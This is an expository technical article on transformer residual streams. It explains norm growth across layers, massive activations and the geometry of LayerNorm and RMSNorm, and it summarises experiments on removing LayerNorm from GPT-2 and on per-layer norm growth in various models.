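# Residual stream norm growth and massive activations in transformers

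## What the residual stream is and how its size is measured

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector of numbers for each token. Each of its many layers changes this vector by adding other vectors to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last addition, the model uses the total to predict the next token.

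The residual stream vector usually grows longer from layer to layer. At a few tokens, very often the first one in the text, a handful of its coordinates, called massive activations, also become thousands of times larger than the rest. Neither stops the model from working, because it rescales a copy of the vector to a standard length before each component uses it. Researchers who work on the stream directly still have to account for its length. For example, when they add a vector to the stream to change the model's behaviour, the right length for that vector depends on the stream's length at that layer.

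### One token's path through the model

Meta's Llama models are a good template because later open models such as Qwen and Mistral borrowed much of their design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes that design step by step.

An embedding table first maps each token to a vector of $d$ numbers. The width $d$ is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones. The vector then passes through $L$ layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. It maps the vector linearly to a wider space (typically three or four times $d$), applies a nonlinear function and maps the result linearly back to width $d$. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and so 64 blocks.

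Every block updates the stream in the same way:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's residual stream before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the function the block computes. (An attention block also takes in the normalised streams of other tokens, which the formula leaves out.) Norm is a normalisation step, either LayerNorm or the simpler RMSNorm, that brings the vector to a fixed length. For RMSNorm that length is $\sqrt{d}$, before any learned adjustment. The output of $F_i$ is called the block's write. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

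Applying the update repeatedly gives the stream at any depth as a plain sum, with $h_1$ as the embedding:

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j))$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues popularized the term "residual stream" in transformer research with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), preferring it to the more common "embeddings" for these vectors. They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Blocks "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. A written vector stays in the sum until a later block adds one that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some feed-forward neurons and attention heads do this, because they read a direction and write its negative.

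They also pointed out that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating it, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Their argument leaves out normalisation, and in trained models some coordinates do stand out. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations occur in the same few coordinates whichever token carries them. A rotation can change the size of a single coordinate but not the length of the vector, so norm growth and massive activations are different properties of the stream even when they occur together.

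### Where the normalisation goes

The update above is the pre-norm design, so called because normalisation comes before the block. The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, which normalises after each addition. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a post-norm model on German-to-English translation and found that it needed a warm-up, a phase in which the learning rate climbs slowly from near zero. With the Adam optimiser, the model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. They traced this to large gradients near the output at the start of training. Pre-norm models had well-behaved gradients at that point and trained without warm-up. By 2025, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers had replaced post-norm, and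 pre-norm was a prevalent choice.

A third design normalises both the block's input and its output, but not the sum of the residual stream and that output. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) credits this "sandwich" scheme to Ding and colleagues in 2021. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named it Peri-LN in their paper *Peri-LN*, and noted that Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2 both normalise the block's output. The name is ambiguous, because an earlier paper on a different architecture used "peri-layernorm" for normalisation placed around the residual connections but never on them.

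| Design | Update | What fixes the length of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $h_{i+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i + F_i(h_i))$ | The normalisation resets it after every block |
| Pre-norm | $h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i))$ | Nothing: neither the writes nor the sum have a set length |
| Sandwich | $h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{Norm}(F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)))$ | Each write has a controlled length, but the sum can still grow |

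In post-norm, the stream's norm cannot keep growing, and anything an early layer writes to it passes through every later normalisation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, notes that in pre-norm, normalisation never directly transforms the stream. This makes it easy to apply the logit lens, which passes the stream from a middle layer through the final normalisation and output matrix.

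Some of the largest models of 2026 have moved away from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes models that keep several parallel streams per token. At each layer, a small matrix mixes the streams, and the layer works on a weighted combination of them and adds its output back to each stream with a separate weight. The mixing matrix has no negative entries, and its rows and columns all sum to one, so mixing alone cannot lengthen the combined state. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model announced by Kimi (2026), uses Attention Residuals. In the full form of this technique, given in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, with learned weights that sum to one. This average cannot be longer than the longest vector in it, but the plain sum in pre-norm, which gives each term a weight of one, can be. Results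 about norm growth in Llama-style models therefore need rechecking before anyone applies them to these architectures.

### Queries, keys, values and softmax

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel and add their results together. Each head multiplies the normalised stream of every token by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including it. (A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so the model cannot look ahead.) The head divides these scores by the square root of the key's width and passes them through the softmax function, which turns scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into shares:

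$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become shares of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The head then adds up the tokens' value vectors, weighted by these shares, and an output matrix maps the result back to width $d$.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. Softmax makes each head's attention shares sum to one, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must go somewhere. The shares are computed from queries and keys, but the content a head moves comes from the values, so a token with a very small value vector can receive most of a head's attention and contribute almost nothing to its output. The mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so its attention to itself is 100% in every head, and the attention block acts on its normalised stream as one fixed matrix.

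### Length, direction and overlap

The norm of a vector, written $\|h\|$, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. For example, a toy stream with three coordinates, $h = (2, 3, 6)$, has norm $\sqrt{4 + 9 + 36} = 7$. Dividing the vector by its norm gives its unit direction, about $(0.29, 0.43, 0.86)$, which points the same way but has length one.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. It depends on the lengths of both vectors as well as on the angle between them. Cosine similarity takes the lengths out:

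$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The table shows what happens when a block adds each of three writes to $h = (2, 3, 6)$.

| Write $w$ | $\|w\|$ | $\|w\| / \|h\|$ | $h \cdot w$ | Cosine with $h$ | New stream | New norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
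| $(6, 2, -3)$ | 7.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | $(8, 5, 3)$ | 9.90 |
| $(0, 1, 2)$ | 2.24 | 0.32 | 15 | 0.96 | $(2, 4, 8)$ | 9.17 |
| $(-1, 0, -2)$ | 2.24 | 0.32 | −14 | −0.89 | $(1, 3, 4)$ | 5.10 |

The last two writes have the same length, yet one makes the stream longer by about 2.2 and the other makes it shorter by about 1.9. A single identity covers every row:

$$\|h + w\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|w\|^2 + 2\,h \cdot w$$

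A write at right angles to the stream always lengthens it. A write shortens the stream only if it points at least partly against it and is not so long that it overshoots.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what each layer contributes by dividing the norm of each write by the norm of the stream it joins, and by taking the cosine similarity between the write and the stream. They interpret a cosine near zero as the block writing a new feature, a negative cosine as it erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine as it strengthening an existing one. They caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which makes the cosine harder to interpret, and that when a block erases one feature and writes another in the same step, the cosine shows only the erasing. The cosine describes a layer's general tendency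 better than it describes any single write.

### Why length and direction need separate accounts

Blocks read a rescaled copy of the stream but add their output to the raw vector. Suppose one token's stream is $(2, 3, 6)$ and another's is $(20, 30, 60)$, which is ten times as long in the same direction. Normalisation gives identical copies, so a feed-forward block produces the same output for both, say $(6, 2, -3)$. The first stream becomes $(8, 5, 3)$, a turn of 45 degrees, while the second becomes $(26, 32, 57)$, a turn of less than 6 degrees. The next block also reads a normalised copy, which keeps little more than the direction, so its input changes a lot for the first token and very little for the second.

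So the stream's length has no effect on what a block reads at that point, but it strongly affects how much any later write can change the stream's direction. Cosine similarities between layers don't reflect this effect because they discard length, and a plot of norms doesn't show whether the stream has turned. The ratio $\|w\| / \|h\|$ of the write's length to the stream's length connects length to direction. When the write is at right angles to the stream, this ratio is the tangent of the angle through which the stream turns.

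### One token or an average of many

Every token has its own residual stream and therefore its own norm at every layer. Published curves of norm against depth usually show one number per layer, which can depend on how researchers combine the tokens' norms. For example, if nine tokens have norm 40 and the first token has norm 2,000, the mean is 236, far from the norm of any token, while the median is 40. Real texts are often similar because the first token often carries massive activations, so many researchers exclude it before averaging.

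Ratios also depend on the order of operations. If a block writes a vector of norm 8 to the stream at each of the ten tokens, the average of the ten ratios of write norm to stream norm is 0.18, but the ratio of the average write norm to the average stream norm is 0.03. Averaging the vectors before taking the norm also changes the result, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The streams $(2, 3, 6)$ and $(6, 2, -3)$ both have norm 7, but their average, $(4, 2.5, 1.5)$, has norm 4.95.

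Some papers, including one by Kim and colleagues, plot the variance of the stream's coordinates instead of its norm. For a vector whose coordinates average zero, the squared norm is $d$ times the variance, so a variance of 1 at width 4,096 corresponds to a norm of 64. Two models of different widths can therefore have the same variance but different norms. Dividing each norm by $\sqrt{d}$ puts them on the same scale.

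### Linear in the writes, nonlinear in everything else

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has "a deeply linear structure", and the unrolled sum bears them out in one sense. Once a model has processed a text, the stream at any layer is exactly the embedding plus all the writes so far, each with weight one. The sum does not make the effect of a change predictable, however. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note hosted by Columbia University's computer science department, works through the case of a researcher who adds a vector $v$ to the stream after some block $q$. Every later block now reads a different input and produces a different write. With primes for the altered run, the stream further on is

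$$h'_{i+1} = h_{i+1} + v + \sum_{j=q+1}^{i} \left[ F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_j)) - F_j(\mathrm{Norm}(h_j)) \right]$$

The vector $v$ persists, but the bracketed terms have no simple form. The note attributes this mainly to the normalisation and the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block, and to a lesser degree to attention, which also draws on other tokens. It adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same trivial sense, with weight one on the latest layer's output and zero on all the others.

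That objection is sound for interventions. The architecture alone does not establish that a steering vector or a logit lens is valid, and according to the note, researchers should judge such methods by their results. The objection is weaker against using the sum to account for size. Unlike a network without residual connections, a pre-norm transformer still has the early outputs in the total at full weight in later layers, so one can measure exactly how much of the final length each of them supplies. Only the last step of the model is close to linear in the ordinary sense, because the logits are a linear function of the final stream after normalisation.

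## What LayerNorm keeps and what it discards

Every block reads the stream through a normalisation step, so a block can respond only to what that step lets through. For a token's stream $h$ with $d$ coordinates, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (h_i - \mu)^2$$

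Here $\mu$ is the mean of the token's own coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of $d$ ones, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gain $g$ and the bias $b$ are vectors of $d$ numbers that the model learns, with separate values at each normalisation step. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. RMSNorm leaves out the mean and the bias:

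$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d + \varepsilon}}$$

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and Llama uses RMSNorm.

### Centring, rescaling, gain and bias

*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (Riechers, 2024) describes LayerNorm as four operations in sequence: a projection, a rescaling, a stretch along the coordinate axes and a shift. The table shows the results of applying both kinds of normalisation to the vector $(9, 3, 3, 1)$, with $\varepsilon = 0$, a gain of $(1, 2, 0.5, 1)$ and a bias of $(0, 0, 0, 1)$.

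| Step | LayerNorm | Norm | RMSNorm | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ | 10 | $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ | 10 |
| Subtract the mean, 4 | $(5, -1, -1, -3)$ | 6 | no centring | 10 |
| Divide by 3 (LayerNorm) or 5 (RMSNorm) | $(1.67, -0.33, -0.33, -1)$ | 2 | $(1.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.2)$ | 2 |
| Multiply by the gain | $(1.67, -0.67, -0.17, -1)$ | 2.06 | $(1.8, 1.2, 0.3, 0.2)$ | 2.19 |
| Add the bias | $(1.67, -0.67, -0.17, 0)$ | 1.80 | no bias | 2.19 |

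Just before the gain, both versions have norm 2, which is $\sqrt{d}$ for $d = 4$. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, give a short proof that the norm at this point is always $\sqrt{d}$. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane orthogonal to the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$, because the centred coordinates sum to zero. The centred vector has norm $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ by the definition of $\sigma$, so dividing by $\sigma$ leaves a norm of exactly $\sqrt{d}$.

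In the example, centring removes the component $(4, 4, 4, 4)$, whose norm is 8, and leaves a remainder of norm 6. This loss is unusually large. A vector of width 1,024 with no particular alignment with the all-ones direction would lose only about a thousandth of its squared length.

LayerNorm discards the mean and standard deviation of each token's coordinates. For example, it gives the same output for $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ and $(19, 7, 7, 3)$, because the second vector is twice the first with 1 added to every coordinate. RMSNorm discards only the vector's length, so it gives slightly different outputs for these two.

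Centring is linear, so a matrix elsewhere in the model could do the same job, but Brody and colleagues found that building it in can speed up learning. They trained a one-layer transformer of width 8 to name the most frequent token in a sequence. With centring, every vector that attention compares against the query is orthogonal to $\mathbf{1}$, so a query that points along $\mathbf{1}$ gives every token the same score and the head takes a plain average. Without centring, the model still learned the task but needed three times as many steps. Brody and colleagues add that such effects appear mainly in small models. For a trained model, Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, treats LayerNorm and RMSNorm as equivalent, because the centring, gain and bias can be folded into neighbouring weights, leaving only the division by $\sigma$.

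### When scale invariance holds

Multiplying $h$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies both $h - \mu\mathbf{1}$ and $\sigma$ by $c$. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the two factors cancel:

$$\mathrm{LN}(c\,h) = \mathrm{LN}(h) \quad \text{for } c > 0$$

The same argument works for RMSNorm. A negative $c$ reverses the sign of everything in the output except the bias. Each token has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so multiplying each token's stream by a different positive factor would not change the output of an attention block that reads all of them.

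The constant $\varepsilon$ breaks the rule for very short vectors. Riechers writes the output so that this is visible. Before the gain, the norm is

$$\sqrt{d}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

which is always a little less than $\sqrt{d}$. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ by default. With that value, the vector $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ comes out with a norm of 2 to five decimal places. After division by 100, it comes out at 1.99, and after division by 1,000 it comes out at 1.38. Once $\sigma$ is far below $\sqrt{\varepsilon} \approx 0.003$, LayerNorm stops normalising and acts like multiplication by a constant of about 316. A vector whose coordinates are all equal has no spread, so its normalised copy is zero before the bias.

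Full residual streams are rarely close to this range. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports norms of about 500 at the first token in an early layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has width 1,024. The typical coordinate size is therefore about 16, and its square is more than ten million times $\varepsilon$. The problem could arise when a researcher normalises a single small write instead of the whole stream.

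### Why the gain turns the sphere into an ellipsoid

People often describe LayerNorm as a projection onto a sphere. This is exact after the division, when every vector has norm $\sqrt{d}$ (leaving $\varepsilon$ aside). The gain then scales each axis separately, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid if the factors differ, and the bias moves its centre away from the origin. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes both steps and pictures tokens as particles that travel over a sphere from layer to layer. In a pre-norm model, that picture fits the normalised copies before the gain. The stream itself can have any norm, and each block has its own gain and bias, so the inputs to different blocks lie on different ellipsoids.

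The gain changes the angles between vectors as well as their lengths. After centring and division, $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ and $(3, 9, 3, 1)$ both have norm 2 and are at right angles. The gain $(1, 2, 0.5, 1)$ changes their norms to 2.06 and 3.5, and the cosine between them from 0 to −0.24. The gain also tilts the hyperplane that contains the normalized vectors. Riechers shows that if no gain is zero, the scaled vectors are orthogonal to $(1/g_1, \ldots, 1/g_d)$ instead of $\mathbf{1}$, before the bias shifts them.

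A block first multiplies its input by a matrix, so LayerNorm's gain can be counted as part of that matrix. Under this convention, LayerNorm's output lies exactly on a sphere, and the block does the stretching. Either way, two streams with high cosine similarity may be less similar after the gain is applied, if it emphasises the coordinates where they differ.

### What happens when the stream changes slightly

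Blocks write to the raw stream, and later blocks see the result only after normalisation, so it helps to know how much a small change to $h$ alters the normalised copy. RMSNorm without its gain and $\varepsilon$ is $R(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\hat{h}$, where $\hat{h} = h/\|h\|$ is the unit direction of the stream. Suppose someone adds a small vector $\delta$. To first order, which means ignoring terms that contain $\delta$ twice, the length changes only through the part of $\delta$ along the stream:

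$$\|h + \delta\| \approx \|h\| + \hat{h}\cdot\delta, \qquad \frac{1}{\|h + \delta\|} \approx \frac{1}{\|h\|}\left(1 - \frac{\hat{h}\cdot\delta}{\|h\|}\right)$$

Multiplying the second expression by $\sqrt{d}\,(h + \delta)$ and again dropping terms with two factors of $\delta$ gives

$$R(h + \delta) \approx R(h) + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(\delta - (\hat{h}\cdot\delta)\,\hat{h}\right)$$

The derivative of RMSNorm is therefore the matrix

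$$J = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h\|}\left(I - \hat{h}\hat{h}^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket removes from $\delta$ whatever part points along $h$, and the fraction in front scales what is left.

The effect of a small added vector on the normalised copy is proportional to $1/\|h\|$. Adding $(0, 0.1, -0.1, 0)$ to $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ changes the normalised copy by about $(0, 0.02, -0.02, 0)$. Adding it to $(90, 30, 30, 10)$, which has the same normalised copy, changes that copy by a tenth as much.

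Because of the bracket, the component along $h$ has no first-order effect. Adding $(0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$ to $(9, 3, 3, 1)$ leaves the normalised copy unchanged, although the added vector is seven times as long as the one in the previous example. If a vector lies only partly along $h$, its parallel part makes the stream slightly longer, which slightly weakens the effect of the perpendicular part. Additions that are large compared with $\|h\|$, as many steering vectors are, turn the stream through an angle too large for the derivative to be accurate, so their effect has to be computed with the exact formula.

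For LayerNorm, the derivative ignores the all-ones direction as well. With $\hat{u}$ as the unit direction of the centred stream, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|h - \mu\mathbf{1}\|}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \hat{u}\hat{u}^\top\right)$$

and in both cases the gain then multiplies each row by its own factor. Some recent architectures apply the bracket from the RMSNorm formula to the writes themselves. In Geodesic Normalization, as Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, the model strips each write of its component along the stream, so the write can only turn the stream.

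### How length still gets through

As with the streams $(2, 3, 6)$ and $(20, 30, 60)$ earlier, later writes of the same size turn a longer stream less. A change along $h$ in a middle layer can therefore alter the model's output even though it leaves the next block's normalized input unchanged. The derivative above describes only that one normalization, not the effect on later layers.

The normalised vector can also carry information about the original length, because normalisation preserves the ratios between coordinates. Suppose a model keeps one coordinate at a fixed value, such as the 1 at the end of $(9, 3, 3, 1)$. RMSNorm turns that coordinate into 0.2. If the other three coordinates double, giving $(18, 6, 6, 1)$, it becomes about 0.1. A block can use this change to detect growth in the rest of the stream. Because the ratios are preserved, a massive activation also makes a token's other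 normalised coordinates very small. RMSNorm turns $(900, 3, 3, 1)$ into roughly $(2, 0.007, 0.007, 0.002)$, which leaves hardly any of the ordinary content for blocks to read.

Trained models use length in this way. Baroni and colleagues studied "confidence neurons", which earlier researchers had found in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2. These neurons write long vectors in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they barely affect any token's logit directly. But they make the stream longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in it. Suppose the final stream gives three tokens logits of 4, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. If a confidence neuron doubles the norm of the stream, the logits halve to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 73.6%, 16.4% and 10.0%, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the ranking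 of the tokens.

To test this, Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their average values. The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%.

### Running GPT-2 without the division

Heimersheim tested whether a trained language model still needs the division by $\sigma$, the only nonlinear part of LayerNorm, by replacing each token's $\sigma$ in GPT-2 Small with a constant, the average over ordinary text. When he did this everywhere at once, the model broke and did not recover. Its loss (the average negative log probability it gave to the correct next token) either overflowed or stayed far above 20, compared with about 3 for the working model. When he froze one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly after each, it recovered.

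Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\bar{\sigma}} + b$$

where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the average $\sigma$ over the tokens of recent training batches, frozen at the moment of replacement. They began with the normalisation before each feed-forward block, one layer after another. They then moved to the normalisation that feeds the queries and keys, then to the one that feeds the values, and finally to the one before the output matrix. An extra loss term rewarded the model for giving all tokens a similar $\sigma$ at the end of the stream. The whole process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 Small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, with about half a million tokens per step.

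As a control, a second copy of each model received the same amount of training with LayerNorm left in place. The table shows the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, the web-text dataset used for the fine-tuning. The last column gives the loss gap on a filtered part of The Pile, a more varied collection.

| Model | Layers | Control | Without LayerNorm | Gap | Gap on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
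| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 0.0671 | 0.0645 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 0.0252 | 0.0628 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 0.0144 | 0.0085 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 0.0253 | 0.0171 |

A gap of 0.025 means the probability given to the correct token is about 2.5% lower on a geometric average. On the filtered Pile, Baroni and colleagues report larger gaps of 0.03 to 0.1 because they compare against the original models, which did better there than the controls. The gaps are small, but longer fine-tuning did not close them. In his earlier experiment on GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim roughly estimated that a 0.05 increase in loss was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. He did not expect anyone to accept that increase in a production model.

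On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was close to the original's. Baroni and colleagues traced the high average to three of the 10,000 sequences. Each contained tokens or token combinations that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, such as a tab after a line break, and the loss on individual tokens reached five million. The likely reason for these extreme losses is that scaling by a constant doesn't limit the norm of a block's input, so a residual stream with too large a norm can make blocks add large vectors that increase it further. Real LayerNorm always gives the input a fixed norm before the gain, and the logits cannot grow without limit.

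### What removal did for interpretability

Interpretability researchers often dislike LayerNorm because its division makes the effect of one component depend on everything else in the stream. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates how much an attention head contributes to a logit by holding the final division fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the logits. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect. The error was zero in the model without LayerNorm, as it must be, because the logits there are a linear function of the final stream plus a constant.

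Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with its value from another text. Many had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, because LayerNorm's derivative is zero along $h$ and the gradient therefore misses changes in that direction. Baroni and colleagues tested the method on 480 prompts that each ask the model to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The errors were about the same with and without LayerNorm, so they probably come mostly from other nonlinear parts of the model.

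The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The confidence neurons still had output weights with large norms, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss. Losing these neurons' effect accounts for only part of the damage from removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three in the control model made its entropy match that of the model without LayerNorm, but a loss gap of about 0.06 remained.

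### Whether the nonlinearity is necessary

In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The workshop version of *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues, 2025) claims only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance, which fits the evidence better. The original GPT-2 does rely on the division, since it fails when every $\sigma$ is frozen without further training. The experiments show that a model with somewhat different weights can do nearly the same job without it, but they cover only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with an architecture from 2019.

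Brody and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect more trouble without the rescaling. If keys have different lengths, some may lie inside the region enclosed by the others, and no query can then give them the highest score. This cannot happen when all the keys have the same length. In a four-layer model of width 8 that they trained without the rescaling, between 32% and 51% of the keys at each layer could not get the highest score from any query. They expected the problem to fade in wider models, where a key is less likely to fall inside that region, and even GPT-2 Small has a width of 768.

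None of this shows that models can learn without normalisation from the start. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, came closer by removing it during the original training. They trained models of up to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They used ordinary RMSNorm for the first 5% of training, then used a gate to gradually replace it with a fixed rescaling. When they kept only the normalisation before the output matrix, the final loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than with RMSNorm throughout.

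That last normalisation turned out to do a separate job. Without it, training can lower the loss just by making the final stream longer. Lengthening the stream by a small fraction $\eta$ multiplies every logit by $1 + \eta$, and the loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(z_y - z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, $p_j$ is its probability and $y$ is the correct token. Whenever the correct token has the highest logit, every term in the sum is positive, so a longer stream means a lower loss. With the final normalisation in place, the derivative along $h$ is zero and this incentive disappears. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed it, the logits grew rapidly. A penalty that held the final stream near a fixed scale largely stopped the growth, and models with no normalisation left then finished 0.8% to 1.8% behind the baseline.

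Models without LayerNorm are poor substitutes for the originals for studying the norm of the residual stream. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the attention block in layer 3 raises the first token's norm from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer. Baroni and colleagues saw this levelling even in runs without the extra loss term that encourages it. The share of attention heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell much less, from 55% to 45%.

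## How residual stream norms change from layer to layer

In many pre-norm models, the residual stream norm of an ordinary token grows by a fairly steady percentage at each layer. The first token usually doesn't follow this pattern, and neither do the first and last few layers.

### Steady growth in GPT-2 XL

The best-known measurements come from Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, and recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer for every token except the first. GPT-4 wrote most of the prompts to resemble GPT-2's training data, and Heimersheim and Turner wrote a few themselves.

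From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer. Over those 36 layers the growth compounds to

$$1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$$

Growth by a constant factor is exponential, so it shows up as a straight line when the norm is on a logarithmic scale.

Heimersheim and Turner repeated the measurement on other GPT-2 sizes, Meta's OPT models, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia models. In most of them, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 Small and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2, the norm grew faster than exponentially, so the percentage increase per layer rose with depth. The norm fell in some of the EleutherAI models. Heimersheim and Turner had not expected this, because a block reads only a normalised copy of the stream and so cannot easily write a vector that cancels part of it. A commenter on their post pointed out that these drops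 all occurred in the last two layers.

### The first token and padding

Heimersheim and Turner left the first token out of their averages because its norm curve has a different shape. In their GPT-2 XL runs, every prompt began with the same end-of-text marker. A first token can attend only to itself, so the marker's residual stream was identical in every prompt. Its norm rose steeply in the early layers, levelled off far above the other tokens' norms and then fell towards the final layers. Padding tokens, which fill out shorter texts so that several can be processed in one batch, had similar curves.

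More recent models differ widely in how much larger the first token's norm is than that of the other tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through each of 16 models and reported each model's largest ratio between the two. The table shows one model from each family.

| Model | Layers | Largest first-token ratio | Layer where it occurs |
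|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 203 | 2 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 42 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 3.5 | 22 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 1.5 | 1 |

The ratio results from training. Gahtan and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.00 in a copy of Gemma 3 4B with random weights.

The ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms can peak while the first token's norm is still rising. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) tracks the token that carries massive activations from the layer where they first appear. That token's norm keeps rising after this layer in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, but peaks there sharply in Qwen3 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio still peaks at layer 2, so after that layer the other tokens' norms grow by a larger factor than the first token's.

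### How large a write has to be

A layer that lengthens the stream by 4.5% must write a vector of a certain minimum size. The triangle inequality gives the bound. For a stream $h$ and a layer's total write $w$,

$$\|h + w\| \le \|h\| + \|w\|$$

If adding a write $w$ to the residual stream $h$ multiplies the stream's norm by $g$, then $\|w\| / \|h\|$ is at least $g - 1$. For $g = 1.045$, the write's norm must be at least 4.5% of the stream's. Heimersheim and Turner prove that when a whole layer multiplies the norm by $g$, the norms of its attention and feed-forward writes must add up to at least $g - 1$ times the norm of the stream that enters the layer.

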